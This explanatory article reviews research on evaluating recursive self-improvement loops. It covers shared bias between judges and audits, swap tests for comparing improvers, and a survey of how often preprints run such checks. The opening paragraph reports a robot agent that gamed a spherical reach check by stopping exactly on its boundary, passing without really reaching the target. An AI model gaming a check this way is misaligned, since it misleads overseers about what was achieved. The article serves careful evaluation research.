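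Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that a robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds, although the rule for promoting changes was stricter than most. A change had to pass replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. One fault was in the check on reaching, which used a spherical boundary. The agent learned to stop exactly on the surface of the sphere. This satisfied the check, but an arm that stops there may still be too far away for the next step.

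The agent made its best early progress after people had repaired the evaluator, which the agent could not change. Once the evaluator reported that no camera could see the target, the agent asked for a model that would choose better viewpoints, and found a bug in the planning software it received. People made about two repairs to the evaluation system for every skill change the loop accepted, so a chart of accepted changes would leave out much of the work that kept the loop going.

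### When the audit shares the judge's bias

An audit on unused tasks can mislead in a similar way if its grader makes the same mistakes as the judge inside the loop. Let b be the judge's bias in favour of a given system, and let λ be the fraction of that bias that the audit's grader shares. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show that on average

audited gain = true gain + λ × (b of the final system − b of the first system)

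Suppose a judge overrates confident-sounding answers. It scores the first system 2 points too high and the final one 12 points too high, while true quality rises by 3 points. The judge's scores therefore rise by 13 points. If the audit's grader shares 60% of the bias, the audit shows a gain of 9 points (3 + 0.6 × 10), three times the real gain.

Comparing the two reports doesn't reveal the true gain either. All of the following combinations would produce 13 points from the judge and nine from the audit:

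| True gain | Increase in the judge's bias | Shared fraction λ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.6 |
| −7 | 20 | 0.8 |

A smaller gain in the audit than in the loop does not necessarily mean that the audit has corrected for the bias. In the last row, the system has become much worse, yet both graders score it as improved.

Only a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's can distinguish real improvement from apparent improvement. Examples are Zhou's hidden answer check, a program that runs the code, or a panel of experts whose agreement researchers have measured. A grader from another model family may still share the bias, as with Zhou's judges. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give the example of MASS, in which one model acts as agent, evaluator and optimiser. One of its two outside judges had also written its practice tasks. MASS improved according to the judges, but its results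 on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat.

### Did the improver get better?

Even a perfectly accurate audit measures only the system a loop has produced. People who claim recursive self-improvement usually also mean that the loop has become better at improving. A curve that rises faster and faster can't establish this, though it seems to support it.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng show why with two versions of a system, A and B, which both score zero. From A, any improver gains 0.1 on average. From B, any improver gains 0.8. For example, A might have many separate faults, while B has one faulty line that makes nearly every task fail. A loop that applies its early improver to A and its later improver to B will record a gain of 0.1 followed by one of 0.8:

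| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Early improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 (never tried) |
| Later improver | 0.1 (never tried) | 0.8 (observed) |

The later improver appears to be eight times as good as the earlier one, though the two have the same effect. It is just as easy to overlook a real improvement, because gains often shrink as a system approaches a perfect score, even if its improver is getting better. When each version of the system is always paired with its own improver, repeating the run any number of times gives results only for those pairings, not for how each improver would do with a different version.

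A *swap test* fills in the others. Researchers give the early and the later improver identical copies of the same starting system and the same budget, then audit the systems each produces. Using two starting systems with the same score is not enough, as A and B show.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) compared an improver with its updated version, starting both from copies of the same system. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2, according to Chen, Zhu and Zheng. The improver can propose changes but cannot promote them or alter the measurements. The result is direct evidence that the updated improver is better, at least from that starting point. Showing that improvers keep getting better would take several such tests in a row.

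Whether an improvement is real can depend on the conditions. STOP, a 2024 system that rewrites its own code-improving program, produced an improver that helped with GPT-4 as the underlying model but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In another system, AIDE², an agent found by the loop and one designed by people each served as the improver in three runs from the same start. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

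The Darwin Gödel Machine's control run kept the improver fixed. Comparing it with the main run tests only whether letting the improver change helps over a whole search. The two runs soon had different agents to improve, so their results don't isolate how a later improver compares with an earlier one.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that an improver's knowledge may be stored in its weights, its code or a memory of past tasks, so a fair swap must give the earlier version its earlier memory as well as its earlier code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. If both improvers receive the same data, the test compares how well they use it. If each collects its own data within the same limits, the test also measures how well they choose what to learn from.

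### What published studies test

To find out how often researchers check such claims, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for preprints posted up to 17 October 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement in their title or abstract. Of 173 papers, 114 ran an improvement loop and evaluated it, and 90 of those described their own system as recursive self-improvement. The field is very young; 106 of the 173 papers appeared after the start of September.

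Of the 90 studies, 60% tested the final system on tasks that were not used in any selection. Only 37% compared the loop with another way of using the same budget, and 19% ran a control such as shuffled feedback. Only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the results. Cost is an obvious reason, since repeating a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's is expensive, but one run isn't enough to tell whether a method works or was lucky that time.

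Cost explains less about the claims of better improvers, because most of the studies making them did run an experiment, though it couldn't isolate the claimed effect. Of the 26 studies, 23 reported a related comparison, and the new process came out ahead in 22 of those. Only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. Another three ran a swap test without stating that the budgets matched, and seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one.

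In 24 of the 114 studies, the study's own data show gains that carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test. The Mendel Gödel Machine's accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its search, but by only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two separate benchmarks. A system for reading electrocardiograms kept reducing its errors on the data that guided it, while its gains on outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38. Such cases may be common, but most studies don't report both kinds of score in a way that would reveal them.

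An AI assistant did much of the classifying. To check its work, a human coder independently classified a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which classifications were the AI's. The third reader sided with the human coder in 174 cases.

The assistant had overcounted the studies that tested on unused tasks, putting them at 66% of the sample when the final figure was 41%. Among the 22 studies in the final sample that described their own system as recursive self-improvement, 45% tested on unused tasks and 14% audited repeated runs, compared with 60% and 22% in the full count. The sample is small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the 60% is probably too high. The figure of four in 26 for comparisons of improvers is more reliable, because a separate human coder who had not seen the assistant's classifications checked those comparisons.
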